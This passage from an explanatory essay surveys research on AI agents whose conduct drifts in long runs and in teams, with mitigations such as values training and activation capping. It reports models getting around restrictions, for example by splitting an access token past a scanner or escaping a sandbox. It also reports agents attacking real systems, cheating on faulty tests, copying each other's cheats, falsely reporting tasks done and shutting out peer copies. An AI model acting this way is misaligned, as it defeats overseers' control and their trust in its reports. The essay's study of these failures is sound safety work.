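Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including copying recent actions, maximising when uncertain, and difficulty keeping several aims separate. Copying fits the Haiku run well, because the model seems to have continued a trend after the reason for it had gone. The records agent could similarly shorten its reports on a busy day and then keep making them shorter, without anyone persuading it that honesty mattered less.

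It is unclear how often this happens. Some runs went well throughout, and the paper does not report overall failure rates. Both models are also old and small, and they had to answer with numbers alone, which left them no room to reason about what they were doing. Performance improved when the instructions explicitly mentioned the need for balance, but some runs still failed.

### The Assistant Axis

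The experiments so far measured what agents did. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined the internals of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to see whether they were still producing the assistant character.

While a model writes, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They averaged the activations for the replies that fitted each role, and did the same for replies in the model's normal voice. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

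axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the other roles.

Any later reply's position on this axis measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is. Consultants, reviewers and other helpful professionals are near the assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and bards are near the other.

When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant's end of the axis, models more readily took on new identities. Qwen normally gave its own name when asked to act as a debugger, but after this push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing them toward that end made models less likely to give harmful answers when a user assigned them a harmful role.

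Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant's end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them near that end, while they moved away when users described emotional pain or pressed a model to say what its own existence was like.

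Coding conversations drifted less than the others, which suggests that the number of turns did not cause the movement. The researchers also tried to predict each reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This fits the idea that each message largely sets the position afresh, because the size of the move would then also depend on where the previous message had put the model. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a criminal but returned to its usual range after the user asked a series of ordinary practical questions.

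The evidence that a conversation's content matters more than its length is fairly good within 15 turns, but a three-week job might have thousands. A user's latest message also reflects the earlier conversation, so its influence isn't fully separate from that of the earlier turns. None of the three models tested was a reasoning model or among the most capable available.

Moving away from the assistant's end of the axis is a risk, but not itself a failure. Replies farther from that end tended to be followed by more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon did more harm. In one of the worst cases of persona drift, Llama 3.3 70B gradually came to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Activation capping, which limits movement along the axis, prevented this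 when the researchers replayed the conversation.

These results are mostly encouraging for the records agent, because its work consists of bounded technical tasks, which kept models in character. It could still move away from technical topics if it began to write about its own situation in its notes. A more serious concern is that a model can behave badly while still sounding like a diligent assistant.

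### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on its staff's use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. To complete its task, the model sometimes got around restrictions on what it could access or share. Earlier models usually stopped at such restrictions and went back to the user, so tests designed for them had not revealed the problem.

Persistence can have this effect even if the model's priorities never change. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that makes three attempts has about a 3% chance of getting past it, while a model that makes 200 has about an 87% chance. A short test may end before the two models behave differently.

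OpenAI found that a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved, so judging each action separately is not enough. In one case, the model told the user that it was getting around a control, so a test of honesty alone would have missed the failure.

Forgetting instructions also contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI reports that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. It gave no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the misconduct was due to forgetting. The company paused access to the model, tested it on situations based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

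Such failures may be fairly easy to reproduce. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each of its tasks four times to see whether agents would exceed their permissions. On tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. Whether an agent exceeds its permissions therefore seems to depend more on the task than on chance, so repeating a well-chosen task a few times may reveal more than a long period of uneventful work.

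### Models that explained away the evidence

Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during security exercises, in runs that lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. Its September assessment instead concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic's experiments let us apply the four explanations of a bad result: mistaken beliefs, lost instructions or skill, role-playing, and changed priorities.

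Mistaken beliefs explain some of the incidents better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed it had permission. When researchers replayed the run, the model interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse because the model could recognise real systems. Fresh copies of it, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this in the reasoning for only about 1% of its steps. Something in its context stopped it from using its ability to recognise them. Stronger hints made the model mention more often that the systems might be real, but had little effect on what it did. Only an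 unambiguous statement stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of the replays.

The order of events is also evidence against an innocent mistake. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, around step 70 of nearly 1,900, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by step 250 and later fell almost to zero. If a false belief had led to the plan, it should have been strongest at the start, but it seems to have grown stronger as the model kept working.

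Lost instructions can't be the main cause, since the original prompts never specified which systems were off limits. But when researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the model's next action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, in 40% when three turns did, and never without a reminder. Three turns add very little to such a long context, so distance from the reminder is a poor explanation for the decline. The model's own activity seems to have outweighed the reminder, as one would expect if agents tend to continue their own patterns.

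Each model was given the role of an attacker whose job was to break in, and this role may have contributed. The replays can't show whether it did, because evidence that a company was real changed both the facts and the story.

Mythos 5 seems to have prioritised its task over the risk of harm very early in the run, so the run's length is unlikely to be the cause. In simulations of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests that training affects how strongly a model prioritises its task, although simulated behaviour may not match real-world behaviour.

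The models did not always try to finish their tasks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a software fault prevented it from ending the task. Another model lost access to its intended target partway through. When researchers replayed that moment and gave the model a way to stop without a penalty, it gave up within four turns every time.

A test that only compared the last day of a job with the first could have missed the problem in Mythos 5, because its conduct was already bad near the beginning. The records agent could face a similar situation on its first afternoon if a batch won't transfer and the only quick solution is to use an account it isn't authorised to use. Researchers should set an impossible task like this both early and late in the run, and give only some copies a way to stop. If the agent misuses the account as often on the first day as on the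 twentieth, time isn't the cause. If it does so only when it can't stop, the operator learns that the misuse depends on having no way to stop, which ordinary work would not have revealed.

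## Testing many copies and groups of agents

An agent in a team reads its colleagues' work, so it can pick up their habits. A team might therefore settle into conduct that few of its members would have shown alone. Human groups do this readily when the right answer is unclear, and psychologists have measured how long the resulting conduct lasts.

### How a group makes a norm

In a completely dark room, a small, still light seems to move. Because the movement is an illusion, people can't check their estimates of how far the light moves. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had people call out their estimates in small groups. Sherif and Cantril report in *The Psychology of "Attitudes"* that each group settled on a typical distance and a range around it. When members later judged the light alone, they kept to the group's standard. People who had first judged alone brought their own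 standards to the group, and their groups converged less closely.

Sherif also tested whether one person could implant a norm in another. In each of seven pairs, one member secretly worked for the experimenter and gave estimates around a prescribed figure, which differed from pair to pair. The other member's estimates moved considerably towards that figure, and when judging alone the next day, most of these seven participants gave estimates even closer to it. Five of them wrote afterwards that their partner had not influenced them.

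The psychologist Solomon Asch and a colleague told ten people that a light's apparent movement was an illusion, then paired each with a planted partner who gave very different estimates of the movement. Five didn't shift their estimates towards the partner's at all. The other five did, apparently because they had forgotten the explanation and still thought the light was moving.

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the same illusion to find out how long an arbitrary norm outlasts the people who started it. Their groups began with mostly planted members, who reported movements of 15 or 16 inches, whereas people judging alone typically reported about four. After each round of estimates, a newcomer replaced one member, until no planted members remained. The exaggeration lasted another four or five of these "generations" as it shrank back towards normal. If each generation kept 70% of the exaggeration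 it inherited, for example, an extra 12 inches would shrink to about 2 inches after five generations.

These people had no right answer to give up, and they lost nothing by agreeing with the group. A norm that contradicts a clear instruction is harder to spread, and recent experiments on agents have tested this.

### A teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

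Vaid registered the plans for all 17 experiments in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

In teams of 4 or 16, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

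Those two figures may exaggerate the effect of the example, because they come from teams whose records developed naturally, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. In later experiments, Vaid avoided this by planting the record and changing one feature at a time. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

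Luna's starting figure of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Most of the difference seems to come from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence and had no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated, which suggests that much of the change in conduct came before any agent had a bad example to follow.

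Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one model's good result doesn't show that its developer's models generally resist copying cheats.

### What rejecting the cheat changed

To isolate the effect of acceptance, Vaid showed agents the same cheating code under different labels. The odds that an agent copied it were about 22 times higher when it was labelled as accepted than when it was labelled as rejected, labelled as accepted but later reversed, or left unlabelled (95% confidence interval 11 to 44). But copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Most agents also copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected from the start.

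One possible reason is that the agents could run the visible tests themselves. The cheat would pass, whatever the label said.

In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the code before labelling it and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Rejection kept the bad code out of the accepted work but left it visible to other agents as an example.

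Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially early on. Each warning was a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. In another test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The experimenter arranged these warnings, but a real team gets one only if a member notices the problem and speaks up.

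The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. The gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes (39% against 32%). Agents seem to need the old text in their context to keep following a group's standard, whereas Sherif's participants could remember it in a new session.

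Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one of the two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

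The last comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because apart from the planted cheater's neighbours, agents weren't randomly assigned to have a cheating neighbour. Warnings, for example, would reduce both the number of cheating neighbours and an agent's own cheating. Copying is probably not the only cause of cheating. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those who saw an empty record did. Whether cheating spreads evidently also depends a good deal on the task, since on the networks' second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater.

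### Conventions, opinions and manners

Groups of agents can also develop preferences that their members don't have individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), two agents at a time, drawn from a population of 24, each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five games but did not know that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models, whole populations settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

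When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents at first chose M 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. By the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and populations then tended to settle on M. The bias came from how agents responded to different histories of wins and losses, so testing single agents with no history would not have revealed it.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. To change the convention, these agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Neither letter was better, so this is weak evidence of how well agents would defend a value. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that collective bias does not change in proportion to group size, so a test with ten agents may be a poor guide to a job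 with a thousand.

Opinions about policy are closer to real attitudes. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, with nine models. One agent at a time learned what all the others supported and then chose a side. If m is the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the chance that the agent chose A was close to

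P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the pull of the majority, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent would choose A about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supported B, it would choose A only about 6% of the time, so the group would stay with B even though every member leaned the other way.

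Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their view to a group of 50. The group switched sides on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, and it did not switch back after the researchers removed the 35 agents. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

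The first case turned out differently from Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, in which the group slowly returned to normal. These agents had no memory, so each was in effect a newcomer every time it chose. But human newcomers also looked at the light themselves, which presumably pulled the group back towards what people normally see. An agent that knows only what its colleagues think has no comparable evidence, though the records agent does as long as it checks the batches itself.

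Models that talk to each other can also pick up each other's conversational habits. Ko and Geiping ran debates between different models as well as between copies of one model, and scored how far each model moved towards its partner. A score of 0 meant that the model ended where it did with its own copy, and 1 meant that it moved all the way to where its partner usually ended. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, while GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering.

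Positions on the topic were less predictable. Several models softened their stance, some changed sides, and Grok 4.1 kept its strong view throughout. A change in a model's tone therefore does not reliably show what else has changed.

One experiment gives some evidence that values help agents resist persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one agent among five coding agents and instructed it to spread a belief. They counted an agent as converted only if the memory file it wrote for itself clearly promoted the belief. Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread among copies of both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini but not Haiku. Agents without a task were easier to convert, and a short warning in their instructions protected them almost completely.

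The researchers used another model to rewrite the persuasive instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. The experiment therefore shows what can spread, but not how often it would spread without this selection. Cheating on a test seems to spread more easily than an openly harmful belief. The cheat helped agents finish their assigned work and looked permitted, so they could adopt it without rejecting anything they said they cared about.

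### Groups outside controlled experiments

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents and tried to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, lasting memory and shared chat channels, and could edit their own instructions. The eleven resulting case studies include unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

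Shapira and colleagues set out to find which failures were possible, so their cases can't be used to estimate how common those failures are. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study provides little evidence about how a team of agents behaves when left alone for weeks. It is still useful for choosing scenarios for a controlled test.

Agents may also form groups that nobody planned. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents separately on a very difficult security test. About 1,200 found one another through a hidden message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an outside investigation, gives the same two figures.

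An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so we can't conclude that seeing the board turned 700 of 1,200 honest agents into attackers. Similarly, people who volunteer for polar stations differ from everyone else before they join. Anderson does report in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

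### What is new about copies

The people in Sherif's groups had different temperaments, and some influenced or resisted the others more. Copies of one model lack this variety, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike they can be. When 30 copies started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In a repeated game in which players could cooperate or betray one another, all the copies chose betrayal at the same moment, and their scores collapsed.

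Chance does produce some disagreement between copies. Luna cheated in 7% of cases when alone, so most copies refused a shortcut that a few others took. But a copy that refuses has no lasting trait that the others lack, and it will very probably cheat too if it then sees in the record that a cheat was accepted.

A copy can also dissent because it knows something the others don't, but its information may not affect the group's decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups have the same weakness. If only one records agent has seen the failed batch, that agent may not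 mention it, or may stop objecting once the others agree that everything passed.

Copies with the same values don't necessarily treat each other well, either. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately. Some shut down the others' work or locked them out of the computer. Copies of Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Testing an agent alone wouldn't show how it treats another agent that is in its way.

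Shared faults also make it less useful to ask many copies for a second opinion. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimate how many independent forecasters a group of N agents is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Among copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, ρ was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The same formula also gives about 1.4 for a thousand copies. Groups of 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy.

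Across different small models, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Larger models may be even less varied. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that models may fail together because some questions are hard. In that case, the shared errors don't show that the models depend on each other, but a majority vote would still be wrong. These were all factual errors, and lapses in honesty might be more or less correlated.

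### One departure or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 copies of the records agent each have a 0.1% chance of hiding a failed batch. The danger depends heavily on whether those chances are independent. At one extreme, each copy hides a failure or reports it regardless of what the others do. At the other, a single shared cause, such as a misleading note in a file that every copy reads, determines what they all do.

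| | Independent chances | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies that depart | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one departs | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 depart | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Chance that a copy and the copy checking it both depart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If each copy's chance of making a false report is independent, most jobs of this size will contain a false report, and honest copies can help the owner find and correct it. If false reports have one shared cause, on average 999 jobs out of 1,000 will have no false reports. In the remaining job, every report may be false, with no honest copy to contradict them.

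The correlation between copies probably lies between 0 and 1. If each copy departs with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the chance that two copies both depart is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.70, the correlation Begin and colleagues found for factual errors, that chance is about 1 in 1,400. A second copy checking the work would then catch only about 30% of the departures, whereas an independent checker would catch nearly all of them.

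Copying makes matters worse because it also raises the average number of departures. Suppose each copy's chance of making a false report is independent at first. Once one does, all the others see that the system accepted the report, and 94% of them follow. The chance that at least one copy makes a false report is still 63%, but the average number that do rises from 1 to about 590. This case is extreme, since the members of a real team would rarely all see the same example in time. Anderson distinguishes this kind of spread from a shared environment that affects many agents directly. An operator who finds 500 false reports would need to know which had happened, because removing the first dishonest agent won't help if the cause is still in a shared file.

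If 1,000 copies do one job and none departs, the tester can be 95% confident that the independent risk in that situation is below about 0.3%. But the test provides only one observation of whether a shared cause arises. To be equally confident that a shared cause arises in fewer than 0.1% of situations, the tester needs about 3,000 different situations without a failure. One copy in each is usually enough, because a cause that affects every copy will affect that one too. Measuring spread still requires large teams, but each team counts as one observation, as each mock prison did.

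### Following the group or continuing a pattern

An agent that cheats after its teammates do might be following a norm, as a person would, or just continuing whatever pattern its context contains. Vaid compares the spread of cheating to human conformity and argues that acceptance works as permission. The strength of the labels' effect supports this, and a measurement inside Llama 3.1 8B supports it weakly. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicitly told that cheating was allowed), the model's internal activity scored 0.49 after a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels, though the margins of error overlap.

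An automatic check, not the other agents, accepted the cheats, and single agents often cheated after only reading how acceptance worked. The agents may have been judging what the people in charge would permit. That would make them more like the Stanford guards, who had hints from the experimenters, than like Sherif's groups.

Other results suggest that agents copy a method regardless of who used it. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt, so the teammate made some difference but wasn't necessary. In another experiment, showing single agents a cheat as an anonymous piece of code raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and saying that it came from an accepted teammate had no further effect.

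The work on opinions doesn't settle the matter. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups had no memory, so they can't have been continuing their own past behaviour when they joined the majority. But a list in which 45 of 49 colleagues support B is itself a pattern, and the easiest way to continue it is to write B again.

A better experiment would separate the examples an agent sees from what it believes about its colleagues. Each records agent would first read old reports from an unrelated project. Half of the agents would read reports that include failed batches, and the other half would read reports that omit them. Within each half, some agents would then learn that their present colleagues always report failures, and others would learn that their colleagues usually don't. All agents would have the same instructions to report every failure, and reporting one would always mean more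 work.

If agents just continue patterns, the old reports will determine how honest the agents are. If they follow the group, the statement about their colleagues will affect their honesty more, even when the old reports conflict with it. A third variation could include a statement that the operator has accepted incomplete reports from another team. If this statement has the largest effect, the agents are responding more to authority than to their colleagues or the old reports.

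Researchers could then repeat Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with agents. A team of four would start with three planted agents that hide failures, and a fresh copy would replace one member each day. Newcomers could read all the earlier reports in some teams, but only talk to their colleagues in others. If the habit of hiding failures survives only in teams that can read the reports, newcomers are probably copying text. If it also survives in the other teams, they are more likely to be learning a norm from one another.

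Copies are easy to replace, so researchers could follow hundreds of such teams for far longer than was possible with people. An operator could also use the results to decide what to do after removing a dishonest agent from a team. If the habit fades within a few generations, as it did among Jacobs and Campbell's participants, the operator may only need to keep checking the reports for a while. If the habit persists, the operator will have to replace all the agents and clear the shared record.

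## Making values hold, and what each measure costs

Developers can replace dishonest agents and clear their shared record after a bad habit has spread. They can also try to prevent the habit, starting with the training that gives a model its values.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and cultivating good judgement and values in it. Rules are easier to check, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of, and a three-week job will probably include others.

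In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training works better when it includes the reasons for good behavior. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refused to do such things in very similar scenarios, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

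The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice had the same effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. Much of the effort in this method therefore goes into writing careful examples.

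Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Some stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. In support of this, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An operator who renames the records agent might therefore unknowingly weaken the effect of some of its training.

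Other 2026 work mostly supports the view that reasons generalise better than rules. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains this with the persona selection model, noting that "I am risk-averse" describes a whole character, while a rule for one situation doesn't. But its training also unintentionally made every model tested more likely to prefer short-term rewards.

Good conduct can also spread from one subject to another. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning with training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests and significantly worse on three. Its average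 gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In another version, the situations were all about health, yet the model avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary model.

These results are encouraging for an agent that will face new situations, but most of the tests were much shorter than a three-week job. The results don't show that a model that resists blackmail in one scenario will still report failed batches after thousands of steps.

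### When later training rewards the opposite

After a model learns its values, developers usually train it further to succeed at tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, but they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this harder case. They taught an open model, gpt-oss-20b, five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. One version learned the rules without reasons, another learned that it must follow them because they were in its constitution, and a third learned reasons based on American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

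After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models with character training were at 60% by then, but matched the original by step 120. Learning reasons for their rules made little difference.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the rules first argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. After separate training rewarded the models for cheating on programming tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats on one of two tests. Teaching a model rules can thus lead it to rationalise breaking them, and may make some misconduct harder to detect.

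This result doesn't quite contradict the research in favour of reasons. The model trained with reasons learned that it should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is a roundabout reason not to help someone make a weapon, and direct concern for the victim might hold up better. The experiment also used one small model, with one round of character training for each set of rules, and rewarded misconduct far more openly than a developer normally would. Still, it is good evidence that explaining a rule can't make up for rewarding a model when it breaks that rule. Developers also have to fix the rewards, by checking every training task for ways to cheat.

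### Practice on long runs

An agent with good values and well-chosen rewards can still lose track of its instructions during a long job. OpenAI says that training its long-running model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. Such training is probably slow, since a developer can grade hundreds of short conversations in the time that one long run takes.

Better memory would help with only some of the failures OpenAI described. In one case, the model was improving a method for training small language models. Its instructions were to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public project's guidelines called for submitting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the guidelines. Practice at remembering the user's instructions might have prevented this. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from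 using an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. It told the user it was getting around a control, so it clearly hadn't forgotten the restriction, and memory training alone would probably not have stopped it.

Training should also include different kinds of work. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to conversations containing harmful requests. The tools were useless for answering those requests, but models trained this way improved faster on the tests of agents. A developer preparing the records agent could similarly vary the tools, the length of the job and how often anyone replies.

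### Activation capping

A developer can intervene in a model's internal activity while it is running. Activation capping, for example, stops the activity from moving too far from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the assistant from other roles.

The developer first records where the model's activity normally lies along the axis and picks a threshold. Lu and colleagues used the 25th percentile of a large set of recorded replies, some in the assistant's voice and some in other roles. The assistant's average happened to lie near that point. At every token, the software then applies this formula in several of the network's layers:

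h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of numbers describing the current activity, v is the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position along the axis, and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and the position becomes 5. The activity in other directions stays the same.

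Capping one layer wasn't enough. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. With these settings, the two models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that tried to draw them into a harmful role. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the same research. The models did as well, or slightly better, on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

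A 60% reduction can still leave many harmful answers. A model that had answered 80% of the prompts harmfully would still answer 32% of them that way. The researchers also chose their settings partly by how well those settings worked on this kind of prompt, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds.

The larger limitation is that an agent can misbehave while staying in character. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* by capping a direction linked to cheating itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them without capping and on 3% or fewer with it, and its ability to solve ordinary problems didn't change significantly. They also pushed the model's activity away from the cheating direction while it wrote stories.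 Its characters then lied less often when honesty would put them at a disadvantage, which suggests that the direction is related to dishonesty more generally, though the effect was modest.

A written list of principles against cheating worked about as well, cutting the rate to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect written instructions to weaken as contexts grow longer, whereas a cap applies at every step. That advantage is plausible, but they didn't compare the two methods over weeks.

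Such interventions can have side effects that a few tests of ability don't detect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that changing one behaviour significantly affected another in 33% to 50% of the pairs it tested, often by making answers longer or shorter. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering could damage abilities outside the set its designers had tried to protect. Capping should do less damage than constant steering because it acts only past a threshold. But if it made the records agent terser, the agent might leave failed batches out of its reports, so a developer should test the agent on its actual job as well as on general ability. An operator who rents a model usually can't apply a cap, because capping requires access to the network's internals.

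### Starting again with a clean context

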